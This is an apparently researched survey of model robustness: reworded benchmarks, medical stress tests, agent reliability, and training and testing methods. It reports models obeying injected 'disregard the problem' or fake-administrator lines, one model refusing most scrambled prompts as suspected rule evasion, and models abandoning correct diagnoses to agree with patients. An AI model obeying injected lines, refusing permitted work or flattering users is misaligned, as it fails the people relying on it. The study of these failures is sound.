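One large study does report a big effect from rewording. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used a language model to replace words in MMLU with synonyms, and the scores of 23 models fell by an average of 7.7 points. Rearranging the sentences while keeping the words lowered scores by only 1.6 points. They conclude that language models depend more on surface vocabulary than on abstract linguistic competence.

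The synonyms may account for part of the losses. One question is about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, and its correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory. In the altered version the option reads "Ladder of necessities". A student could work out what that means, but the question no longer tests quite the same knowledge. The losses were also similar across the eighteen models that scored above 60% on the original questions. Each lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, from an 8-billion-parameter model to the strongest in the study. We would expect roughly this pattern if the synonyms had spoiled the same share of questions for every model.

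On a clinical test with free-form answers, where no option has to match a textbook term, 19 of the 23 models lost less than 2 points out of 50. When Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o replace words in the questions, Claude lost 0.1 points and the largest Qwen model lost 0.5. Tests of rewording are therefore reliable only if the new wording keeps the original meaning, and technical terms need special care because they often have no true synonym.

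### Prompts with high scores are steadier

So far the comparisons have been between models. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, compared prompts for a single model, Qwen-plus. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as programming, mathematics and creative writing, and made ten variants of each with changes of style, irrelevant background, vaguer wording or typos. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 100. Instructions with a higher mean score across their eleven versions also had a smaller spread:

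$$\text{mean score}\approx 93.6-1.08\times\text{standard deviation},\qquad R^2=0.70 .$$

An instruction whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 would therefore have a mean of about 88, and one with a standard deviation of 20 a mean of about 72. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law. If it holds generally, choosing prompts by their average score would also select the stable ones, whereas the argument about average performance predicts that choosing models this way produces fragile ones.

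Some of the relation between mean and spread is arithmetic, though. If ten versions of an instruction score 90 and one scores 30, the low score reduces the mean to 84.5 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 17. Scores also can't exceed 100, so those for a prompt with a mean of 97 can't rise far above it. The judge was given all eleven replies together and instructed to score them differently even when the differences were subtle, which probably added to the spread.

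A second experiment distinguishes the average score from the spread more clearly. Xie and colleagues rewrote prompts to include technical terms and explicit instructions, on the theory that these leave the model less to interpret. For programming tasks, the average score rose from 77 to 83 and the standard deviation fell from 13 to 8. For creative writing, the standard deviation fell from 9 to 4, but the average also fell, from 79 to 73. Anyone choosing creative-writing prompts by average score alone would therefore have kept the original versions, whose scores varied more.

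### Altered mathematics problems

GSM-Symbolic used 100 arithmetic problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tests newer models on the original versions of those problems and on 4,473 altered ones, with up to five levels of severity. The first row of the table gives each model's ordinary accuracy on the unaltered problems. The other rows give accuracy with more weight on the problems whose text changed most. OpenAI's o4-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

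| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered problems | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Rewording | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
| Typos and other noise | 99% | 94% | 85% | 47% |
| Changed layout | 99% | 95% | 81% | 73% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Longer text on the same topic | 99% | 93% | 65% | 78% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |

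Rewording, noise, layout changes and irrelevant text hardly affected the two strongest models. The older GPT-4o mini lost more than 20 points when problems included irrelevant sentences. The strongest models' results look like progress since GSM-Symbolic, but the two studies used different prompts, and Golsefid's irrelevant sentences differ from the misleading clause in the earlier study.

All four models did worse with conflicting instructions, where an extra line says to disregard the problem or claims an administrator's authority. Following such a line is a different fault from misreading a typo, and it may have more to do with how developers train models to prioritize instructions from different sources.

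Golsefid also altered some problems so that they no longer had an answer. The models noticed missing information in more than 90% of cases. But when a problem had an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini pointed this out in only 7% or 8% of cases, and otherwise mostly did the arithmetic and returned a number. The image classifiers that kept their answer after someone had turned a 3 into a 5 made a similar mistake. A test can't detect this mistake if it only includes changes that should leave the answer the same.

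The best reasoning models can still solve problems after much harsher changes. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies thirteen transformations to problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for schools. For example, it reverses the order of the words, mixes two problems letter by letter, or writes the text into a grid that must be read along a winding path. The prompt explains how to undo every transformation except one, which only inserts "not not" before words. A person could decode the text with pen and paper, but the decoding is a puzzle in itself, unlike reading past a typo.

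GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. The open-weight models lost far more on average, with 47% for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and 53% for Nvidia's Nemotron 7B. Simple word substitutions caused them little trouble. They failed mainly when the change broke words into single characters, which also breaks the tokens that the model learned from, and some models then solved nothing. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on one set of problems when the winding path ran along the rows of the grid but 65% when it ran down the columns. Answers that exceeded the length limit counted as wrong, so part of the loss may come from models that were still decoding when they reached it.

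Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, about as much as the weakest open-weight models, but its loss came from refusing to answer most of the prompts that involved scrambled symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassify such text as an attempt to get around its rules. A refusal is still a failure for someone who wants an answer, but we can learn almost nothing from the score about how well Claude reasons.

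A separate test left the problems unaltered but put several in a single prompt and scored only the last one. Accuracy on that last problem fell in every open-weight model tested, across sizes from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. In the models whose internals the researchers examined, 10% to 16.5% of the attention (the weight a model gives to earlier tokens as it writes) still went to the earlier problems and their solutions.

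A model can pass a test that keeps the original numbers by remembering the answers. The arithmetic problems that Golsefid used have been public since 2021. Changing the numbers prevents this, as DynaMath's designers did with their visual questions. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, are doing the same for 180 olympiad-level problems, half of them never published. Mathematicians write each solution as a short program that computes the new answer when the numbers change, such as the lengths of a triangle's sides. The organisers report that such variants can systematically mislead frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro. The strong results on reworded and scrambled problems therefore don't yet show that the same models can cope with new numbers in problems this difficult.

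### Patients who ramble or contradict the evidence

Patients don't present symptoms in the tidy order that medical test questions use. For *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) wrote 240 clinical cases and gave each to seven models twice, once as a clean summary and once in a form closer to a real conversation. They tested six kinds of change on 40 cases each, including irrelevant detail, colloquial language, emotional language, a scrambled order of events, and a patient who contradicts the findings.

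The models performed almost equally well on the clean cases. Five of the seven got 39 out of 40 right on a task that asked which problem was most urgent, and the two groups that differed most in cost and size, commercial systems and small compressed ones, had similar scores. The models differed more on the realistic versions. When the text included irrelevant detail, scores for how much relevant information a reply contained, and how concisely, ranged from 0.64 for the worst model to 4.98 for GPT-5.

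The contradictory patients produced the most worrying result. In one case, laboratory values indicated liver damage from alcohol, but the patient firmly denied drinking. GPT-5 made the correct diagnosis from the clean summary and dropped it after the denial. The table shows the share of initially correct judgments that each model reversed in such cases.

| Model | Correct judgments reversed |
|---|---|
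| DeepSeek | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10% |
| Qwen3-Max | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B after medical fine-tuning | 50% |

Shen and colleagues think that training on human feedback has made GPT-5 too ready to agree with users. That is plausible, but the study did not test it. GPT-5 reversed only nine judgments, and the difference from DeepSeek is barely significant (p = 0.039) in a study that made many comparisons. A contradiction also adds misleading content, so this is a harder test than rewording. The fine-tuned model is the most relevant to average performance. Developers fine-tune on medical text to make models better at medicine, but this one became less stable than the model it came from.

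Another model in the study, a compressed version of Qwen3 that stores its parameters with less precision, shows why stability alone is a bad target. It reversed only 5% of its judgments when patients contradicted the findings, slightly fewer than DeepSeek, but this was partly because it used so little of the information in the text. When the text included irrelevant detail, its replies scored about a fifth as high as GPT-5's for relevant information.

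Rewording can also affect medical answers. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example in which changing the sentence structure changed a model's diagnosis from chronic lung disease, which was correct, to fluid on the lungs. However, the study used old models such as GPT-3.5.

### Agents that act on instructions

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. Misreading a request can therefore lead it to take a wrong action, such as issuing an incorrect refund. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

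They measure robustness as a ratio of success rates:

$$R=\min\!\left(\frac{\text{success rate under the change}}{\text{success rate without it}},\;1\right).$$

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% has a ratio of 0.90. One that falls from 40% to 32% also loses 8 points, but its ratio is 0.80 because it loses a larger share of its original score. The ratio is capped at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better under the change.

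Rabanser and colleagues calculated the ratio for three kinds of change. In the first, tools failed at random with a probability of 20%, for example by timing out. In the second, the tools worked but used different names and formats for dates and other data. In the third, GPT-4o reworded each task's instructions in five ways without changing their meaning.

Most models were close to the maximum on the first two, so they had little room to improve. Scores differed much more between models when instructions were reworded. Many still did worse, and the latest models had generally improved only modestly. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with broken tools but have trouble with reworded instructions. One possible reason is that an agent gets an error message when a tool fails and can try again, but gets no such signal when it misreads a request.

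The ratio compares averages, so an agent gets a perfect score if it succeeds on the same number of tasks after the rewording, even if they are different tasks. The sample of 26 customer-service tasks is also small, with each task making up almost 4% of the total.

Agents are inconsistent even when the input stays the same. The researchers ran each task five times and gave it a score of $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of successful runs. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. The average score was low for all the models, even though the researchers turned off random sampling wherever the model allowed it. Some of the failures on reworded tasks would therefore have happened with the original wording too. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones and sometimes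 less so, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

Other measures improved more. Newer models estimate more accurately how likely they are to have succeeded, and they break the rules of a task less often. Rabanser and colleagues also combined consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence into one score. But over two years of new models, that score rose only moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks, lagging behind the rise in success rates.

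## Training and design practices that make models more stable

To make a model less fragile, developers can change the training objective or the data, or build a requirement for stability into the model. They can also accept that the model is fragile and design the surrounding system to catch its mistakes. All of these approaches have worked in some tests, but they usually require more computing or labelled data, or reduce accuracy. They often help only with the kind of input change that the developer planned for.

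### Training on the worst variation of each example

Adversarial training replaces the mean loss on the original examples with the mean loss on the worst variation of each one:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y_i\big)$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this formula into a practical method. For each batch of images, the computer first carries out the inner search for a harmful version of every image. It starts from a random point within the allowed distance and repeats the step

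$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big).$$

Each repetition applies the fast gradient sign method with a small step size $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel that exceeds its limit back within it. The outer update then adjusts the parameters as in ordinary training, but using the altered images. Because this changes the parameters, the next batch needs a new search.

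The search may miss the worst variation, since the loss has many peaks around each image. To test how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The peaks were far apart but almost equally high, so one search was usually about as good as many. This is good evidence about attacks that follow the gradient, but it can't rule out a rare, much higher peak that they don't reach.

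"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 images that were altered to increase its error. Each pixel could change by up to 8 levels out of 255, and the training procedure searched for harmful changes in seven steps of 2 levels. The network classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack its accuracy was 45.8%, whereas ordinary networks get almost nothing right under attacks of this size. The method also needs a large network. Small networks trained against strong attacks gave every image the same class, although they could learn the task by ordinary training.

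Each search step takes about as much computing as an ordinary update, so seven steps make training take roughly eight times as much. A single large step takes less, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way on large changes resisted only that step and not a longer search. Newer single-step methods do better. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports one that beat two multi-step methods on CIFAR-10 with about a tenth of the computing. Such methods can still fail badly on other data. In *SORA* (2026), an existing single-step method classified 74.9% of unmodified images correctly on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, but only 1.9% under AutoAttack. The paper's own single-step method scored 84.9% and 35.5%.

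*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that adversarial training mainly protects a network against the types of attack it trained on. In Mądry and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply once attacks went slightly beyond the limit used in training. In 2019, Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training helped networks cope with noise and blur but made them worse under fog and altered contrast. Their explanation is that it makes a network rely less on fine detail, which noise and blur damage, and more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

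### Training on the worst group

Worst-group training also replaces the average over all examples, but it minimizes the loss on the group of examples where the model does worst, rather than on the worst variation of each example. Sagawa and colleagues tested it in 2020 on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds. In the training set, about 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network that got all 56 wrong would lose only 1.2 percentage points of average training accuracy.

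Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\mid \text{group } g\big]$$

In practice, the training algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every update it multiplies the weight by $e^{\eta\ell_g}$, where $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a small constant, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 2 and 0.1. With $\eta=0.1$, the first group would have about 45 times the weight of the second after 20 updates.

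| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large parameters | 96.6% | 84.6% |

The penalty matters because a large network can memorise the whole training set, including the 56 unusual images. The loss is then close to zero in every group, and group DRO has nothing left to correct. A strong penalty stops the network from memorising everything, so which images it gets wrong depends on the training objective, and ordinary training gives up accuracy on the small group.

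In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary training on Waterbirds reaches 84.1% on average, lower than in Sagawa and colleagues' results, and 69.1% for the worst group. Much of the difference in averages probably comes from weighting, because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training data, while the test set splits each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds.

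Newer methods reach about 90% accuracy on the worst group. One retrains only the network's last layer on held-out data, which raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% and average accuracy from 84.1% to 92.2%. The ordinary network must therefore have already learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer relied too much on the background. Retraining the last layer can't work if the network never learned the stable pattern, as happened with the digits and photographs in Shah and colleagues' experiment.

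Improving accuracy on the worst group can substantially lower average accuracy. On CheXpert's chest X-rays, a model trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 88.6% but only 41.7% in its worst group. Retraining the classifier with balanced classes raised worst-group accuracy to 74.6% but lowered the average to 79.3%, so a developer choosing by average accuracy would reject the retrained model.

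Group labels are expensive too, and some methods that don't train on them still use them to choose settings. Just Train Twice trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 86.7% when developers tune it by worst-group score, but Gourabathina and colleagues got only 71.2% when they tuned it without group labels. The figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that much of the method's benefit comes from choosing the model by its worst-group score.

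A list of groups may also leave one out. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any division of the data into groups includes at least one group whose omission can make group DRO useless or harmful. Either ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups, or some solution that is optimal for them does worse on the missing group than ordinary training would. In practice, an incomplete list often still helps. On a collection of online comments, group DRO with labels for only one identity category at a time raised accuracy on the worst of all the groups from 48% to between 63% and 67%.

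In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) form groups without any labels by drawing random subsets of the training data, since some subsets may happen to contain more of a hidden group. They explain that preparing for every distribution close to the training data isn't enough, because if a rare group becomes common, the new mixture can be very far from the old one.

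### Altered copies and rebalanced data

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of each example that keep the original label. If the copies vary in brightness, for example, a pattern that depends on exact brightness stops predicting the label reliably, so ordinary training is less likely to produce a model that uses it.

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) compares five ways of making the copies. AugMix blends several randomly edited versions of an image, RandAugment applies random edits in sequence, and PixMix mixes in other pictures. DeepAugment and StyleAug use image-generating networks to distort a picture or change its style. The last two rows of the table give accuracy on picture styles absent from training, such as sketches or clip art.

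| | Ordinary | AugMix | RandAugment | PixMix | DeepAugment | StyleAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 30.5% | 15.2% | 19.7% | 10.6% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| Error, CIFAR-10 under attack ($\ell_\infty$) | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy, PACS | 79.8% | 82.1% | 83.4% | 79.5% | 64.4% | 83.7% |
| Accuracy, OfficeHome | 68.2% | 68.5% | 67.4% | 63.7% | 44.7% | 64.5% |

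PixMix removed about two-thirds of the errors on corrupted images, but it did not protect against this attack and lost 4.5 points on OfficeHome. Only AugMix beat ordinary training on OfficeHome, by 0.3 points.

Yoo and Yoon argue that augmentation works when some of the altered copies stay close to the original image. DeepAugment's results fit this claim well. It made almost no close copies on CIFAR-10 and didn't help, but it made many on ImageNet and cut the error score on corrupted images from 69.4 to 56.7. StyleAug's results are harder to explain, because it made no close copies on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and very few on ImageNet, yet it gave the best result on PACS. Closeness may matter more for noise and blur than for changes of style.

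Training on one corruption can also teach a network to handle only that corruption. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on distorted images. The networks outperformed people on the exact distortion they had trained on but did very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, didn't help with uniform noise, although the two look alike to people. A developer who trains and tests on the same corruption will therefore overestimate how stable the model is.

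Adding altered copies of training images doesn't remove a misleading correlation if every copy keeps it. For example, blurring a photo of a waterbird on water leaves the bird on water. Developers can instead rebalance the data so that the background no longer predicts the type of bird. Cutting each of the four groups in the Waterbirds dataset to 56 images would do this but leave only 224 of the 4,795 images. Showing the rare images more often keeps all the data, though the network may memorise the repeated images. In 2022, Idrissi and colleagues found that simple balancing like this was competitive with more complex methods for improving accuracy on the worst-performing group, and faster to train.

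Someone has to know about a correlation before removing it from the training data, and removing it may lower the usual test score, as happened when Zech and colleagues balanced the two hospitals' pneumonia rates. Careless curation can also create new weaknesses, as the quality filter on one CLIP model's training data may have done.

### Penalising different answers to equivalent inputs

If a model should treat two inputs alike, developers can add that requirement to the loss. A consistency loss penalizes the difference between the model's outputs for two versions of the same input, and it often needs no labels. A model that gave every input the same output would avoid the penalty entirely, so the loss also needs a second term that keeps the model useful.

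Liu and colleagues applied this to a CLIP model whose embeddings moved when images were compressed. If $f$ is the original model, $f'$ the new one and $x'$ a compressed version of image $x$, fine-tuning minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(f'(x),f'(x'))\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(f(x),f'(x))\big],$$

where the cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction. The first term pulls the two versions of an image together, and the second keeps the new model close to the old one. With 20,000 unlabelled images and $\lambda=1$, embeddings of compressed images moved closer to the originals, while accuracy on unmodified images hardly changed. With $\lambda=0$, the model became more stable but less accurate. The possible benefit was modest, since compression had cost this model little accuracy in the first place.

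For language models, the two versions can be different wordings of a prompt. One method, PPCL, penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's outputs $p$ and $q$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under the other, the penalty is about 0.10. If the second probability is 0.1 instead, the penalty is about 0.37.

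### Prompt-agnostic language models

In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) compared PPCL with other ways of making models less sensitive to wording. Sadrieh trained two small models and two with 8 billion parameters on up to 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 datasets covering types of task not included in training. Each dataset had several prompt templates written by people.

Usually no single wording was best or worst for every question. Sadrieh measured this by comparing two gaps. The local gap is the average difference between the best and worst template for each question, and the global gap is the difference between the best and worst templates' average scores:

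$$\rho=1-\frac{\text{global gap}}{\text{local gap}}$$

Suppose template A works only for the first of two questions and template B only for the second. Both average 50%, so the global gap is 0, the local gap is 1, and $\rho$ is 100%. In the experiments, $\rho$ averaged 54%. Comparing average scores would therefore hide more than half of the instability, and choosing the template with the best average can't remove that part.

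PPCL gave the best results on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on just the first template. On the Llama models, it made outputs more consistent for familiar tasks and wordings, but this advantage disappeared on new ones. Another method, CoIN, trains the model to give different wordings of a question similar hidden states. When Sadrieh applied it to the hidden state at the end of the prompt, the states for each question grouped together, but accuracy stayed about the same on one small model and fell by 4.4 points on the other. Liu and Chu had reduced prompt sensitivity by forcing hidden states to match, but training a model to match them evidently doesn't always have the same benefit.

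Sadrieh found that, for 57% of the parameters in a small Llama model, at least two wordings produced updates in opposite directions, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the size of the update. Sadrieh's own method, Prompt-TIES, first drops the smallest fifth of the changes for each wording. For each parameter, it then finds the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction. If three wordings produce changes of +0.5, +0.4 and −0.6, the ordinary mean is +0.1, but Prompt-TIES ignores the −0.6 and uses +0.45.

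On the two small models, this method and a close variant roughly halved the variation in scores between wordings of the same question. Accuracy improved on one model and fell on the other. The advantage disappeared on the larger models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters. The method also needs much more memory because it stores a separate set of changes for every wording.

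The measure of variation leaves out questions that a model gets wrong in every wording. A method could therefore appear to reduce variation by making a model always fail questions it used to answer correctly in some wordings. This happened with at least one of six difficult questions that Sadrieh inspected, although it can't fully explain the reduced variation in the model whose accuracy rose.

Even after this training, the gap between the best and worst templates was 34% to 57% of the average score, depending on the model. Some of this gap may reflect the form of the answers, because the main score counts overlapping words. When Sadrieh instead checked which of the possible answers the model rated most likely, the gap shrank for every model.

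### Architectures with built-in invariance

A penalty encourages stability on the training examples, but a model's design can sometimes guarantee it. Suppose $G$ is a complete set of changes that shouldn't matter, such as rotating a microscope image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Averaging the model's output over all of them gives

$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}f(gx).$$

If someone rotates $x$ by 90 degrees, the sum covers the same four images in a different order, so the output is exactly the same. Computing the sum takes four runs of the model. Doing the same for the order of four options in a multiple-choice question would take 24 runs, one for each ordering. Some architectures avoid the repeated runs by building the symmetry into their layers.

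The guarantee covers only changes that form such a complete set. Nobody can list every rewording of a question, and applying one rewording after another may change the question's meaning. The symmetry must also suit the task, since a model that gives the same output when an image is rotated 180 degrees can't distinguish a 6 from a 9.

Shifting an image by one pixel can change the output of many convolutional networks. These networks apply the same filter everywhere in an image, so the filter's responses shift with the image. But many networks then keep only every second response, and a one-pixel shift changes which ones they keep. In 2019, Richard Zhang added a slight blur before this step, which made several networks more stable under shifts and also more accurate on ImageNet.

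### How plain training compares

Many methods meant to make models more stable look good partly because the ordinary models they are compared with were tuned less carefully. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, seven tests in which models train on images from several sources and are then tested on images from a new one. They gave every method the same kind of network and the same budget for trying out settings. No method beat ordinary mean-loss training by more than about a percentage point in average accuracy. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because developers can't tune on data from a source they haven't seen.

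Some later methods improved on this baseline. Also in 2021, Cha and colleagues averaged a network's parameters over many points in its training and beat the best previous results by 1.6 points on average across five of these datasets. Their method kept the ordinary mean loss, which supports the view that a special objective isn't always necessary. Sadrieh similarly found that shuffling all the wordings together and training with the ordinary loss gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models.

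Gourabathina and colleagues tested 15 alternatives to ordinary training on GRACE, a registry of heart patients, without using group labels for training. Ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%. Thirteen of the alternatives scored lower, including Just Train Twice at 67.2%, and the other two scored higher by less than a point, about as much as results varied between runs.

Yet the best methods improved the worst group by more than 20 points on Waterbirds and more than 30 on CheXpert. These gains were probably larger than on GRACE because there was more to fix. Ordinary training left the worst group 47 points below the average on CheXpert, but less than two points below it on GRACE. A developer could measure this gap first to judge whether a special method is worth trying.

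### Safeguards outside the model

A system can put inputs into a standard form before they reach the model, for example by correcting spelling or adjusting exposure. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton tested this in 2019 on a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Changing one well-chosen character in each review cut the model's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and adding a separate program that recognised misspelled words raised it to 75%. Such a program can also erase important information, for example by treating an unusual drug name as a typing error.

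Developers can also limit the conditions in which a system works, as Google did with the quality threshold in the Thai clinics. This works only if the system can detect inputs outside the limit, which is possible for a dark photograph but not for a two-pixel shift that leaves the picture looking normal. The limit can also burden users, as it did the Thai patients.

Another option is to combine several models or several versions of an input. Bunzel found that, of 98 CIFAR-10 models designed to resist attack, the one with the highest ordinary accuracy combined a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Its ordinary accuracy was 4.3 points below that of the best ordinary model, compared with an average gap of 12 points. A system can also ask a language model the same question in several wordings and take a vote. If each of five wordings has an independent 70% chance of being answered correctly,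 the majority is right about 84% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 32% of the time. Voting makes answers to hard questions steadier too, even when they are wrong, and five wordings take five times as much computing. Randomised smoothing applies a similar vote to many noisy copies of an image and can provide a mathematical guarantee.

A system can also pass a case to a person when the model's answers to different versions of an input disagree. The threshold needs care because many inputs have at least one variation that changes the answer, so sending every disagreement to a person would create a lot of work. It would also miss consistent mistakes, such as GPT-4o's repeated misreading of the same graph.

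Referring the right cases to staff can change which model is better. Models A and B from the first section both scored 96%, but B made most of its errors on dim photographs. If staff graded the 100 dim photographs, A would be wrong on 4% of the rest and B on only 1%. B, the more fragile model, would then be the better choice, provided the system could reliably recognise a dim photograph.

Many systems hand off cases when the model's confidence is low, but this can fail for the groups on which the model is least accurate. In 2021, Jones and colleagues found that declining low-confidence cases raised average accuracy on the rest but often widened the gaps between groups, and accuracy in some groups fell as the models declined more cases. A network that relies on the background may be very confident that a waterbird on land is a landbird, so it gives the wrong answer there and hands off other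 cases it would have got right. When they first used group DRO to make accuracy similar across groups, declining uncertain cases improved accuracy in every group.

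## How robustness is tested and certified

Testing a model on random variations of an input gives an estimate of how often it fails. A directed search can find failures that random trials would almost never hit. Only a proof can rule out failures, and it covers only the input changes it specifies.

### Sampling ordinary corruptions

The distorted photographs on which the fifty copies of ResNet-50 varied so much came from ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this benchmark, which applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather and lighting effects, and four digital changes such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Most imitate something that happens to real pictures, such as the Gaussian noise that appears in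 low light. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so there are 75 distorted versions of every photograph.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the benchmark compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}} .$$

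The mean of the 15 corruption errors is the model's overall score, and lower is better. A second version, the relative corruption error, subtracts each network's error on clean images first:

$$\text{Relative }\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)} .$$

Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 40% of clean images and 80% of foggy ones, averaged over the severity levels, while a newer network misclassifies 20% and 64%. The newer network's corruption error is 64/80, or 80%, so it makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet. But its relative corruption error is 44/40, or 110%, because fog raises its error rate by 44 percentage points and AlexNet's by 40.

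ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs, but its mean corruption error was 76.7%, only 23% lower than AlexNet's. By the relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress between the two generations of network. SqueezeNet, a small network, was slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean images but slightly less accurate on corrupted ones.

The overall score is an average of averages, so it can hide weakness to a particular corruption. ResNet-50's corruption errors ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for glass blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on the benchmark's corruptions, since a network trained on one distortion may still fail on another.

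Their companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures stability instead of accuracy. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames in which, for example, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. The score depends on how often the model's answer changes from one frame to the next. If it changes 5% of the time, a sequence of 31 frames contains 1.5 changes on average.

### Three thousand variants without a failure

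Suppose a model handles 3,000 random variants without a single failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a run would be

$$(1-0.001)^{3000}\approx 0.05 .$$

If a model is tested on $n$ variants without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below roughly $3/n$. This limit is about 1% for 300 variants and 0.1% for 3,000, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million variants.

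The limit applies only to the conditions from which the developer drew the variants. Testing 3,000 versions of one photograph gives a failure rate only for that photograph. Testing one version each of 3,000 photographs gives an average failure rate across photographs, but if the model always fails on a type of photograph that makes up one in 2,000, the test has a 22% chance of including none of them. Ten versions each of 300 photographs provide less information than 3,000 independent trials, because failures tend to cluster on the same photographs.

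None of this limits the worst case. A model that has passed a million random trials can still give a wrong answer after one directed change, as in the example of the linear score with 150,528 input values.

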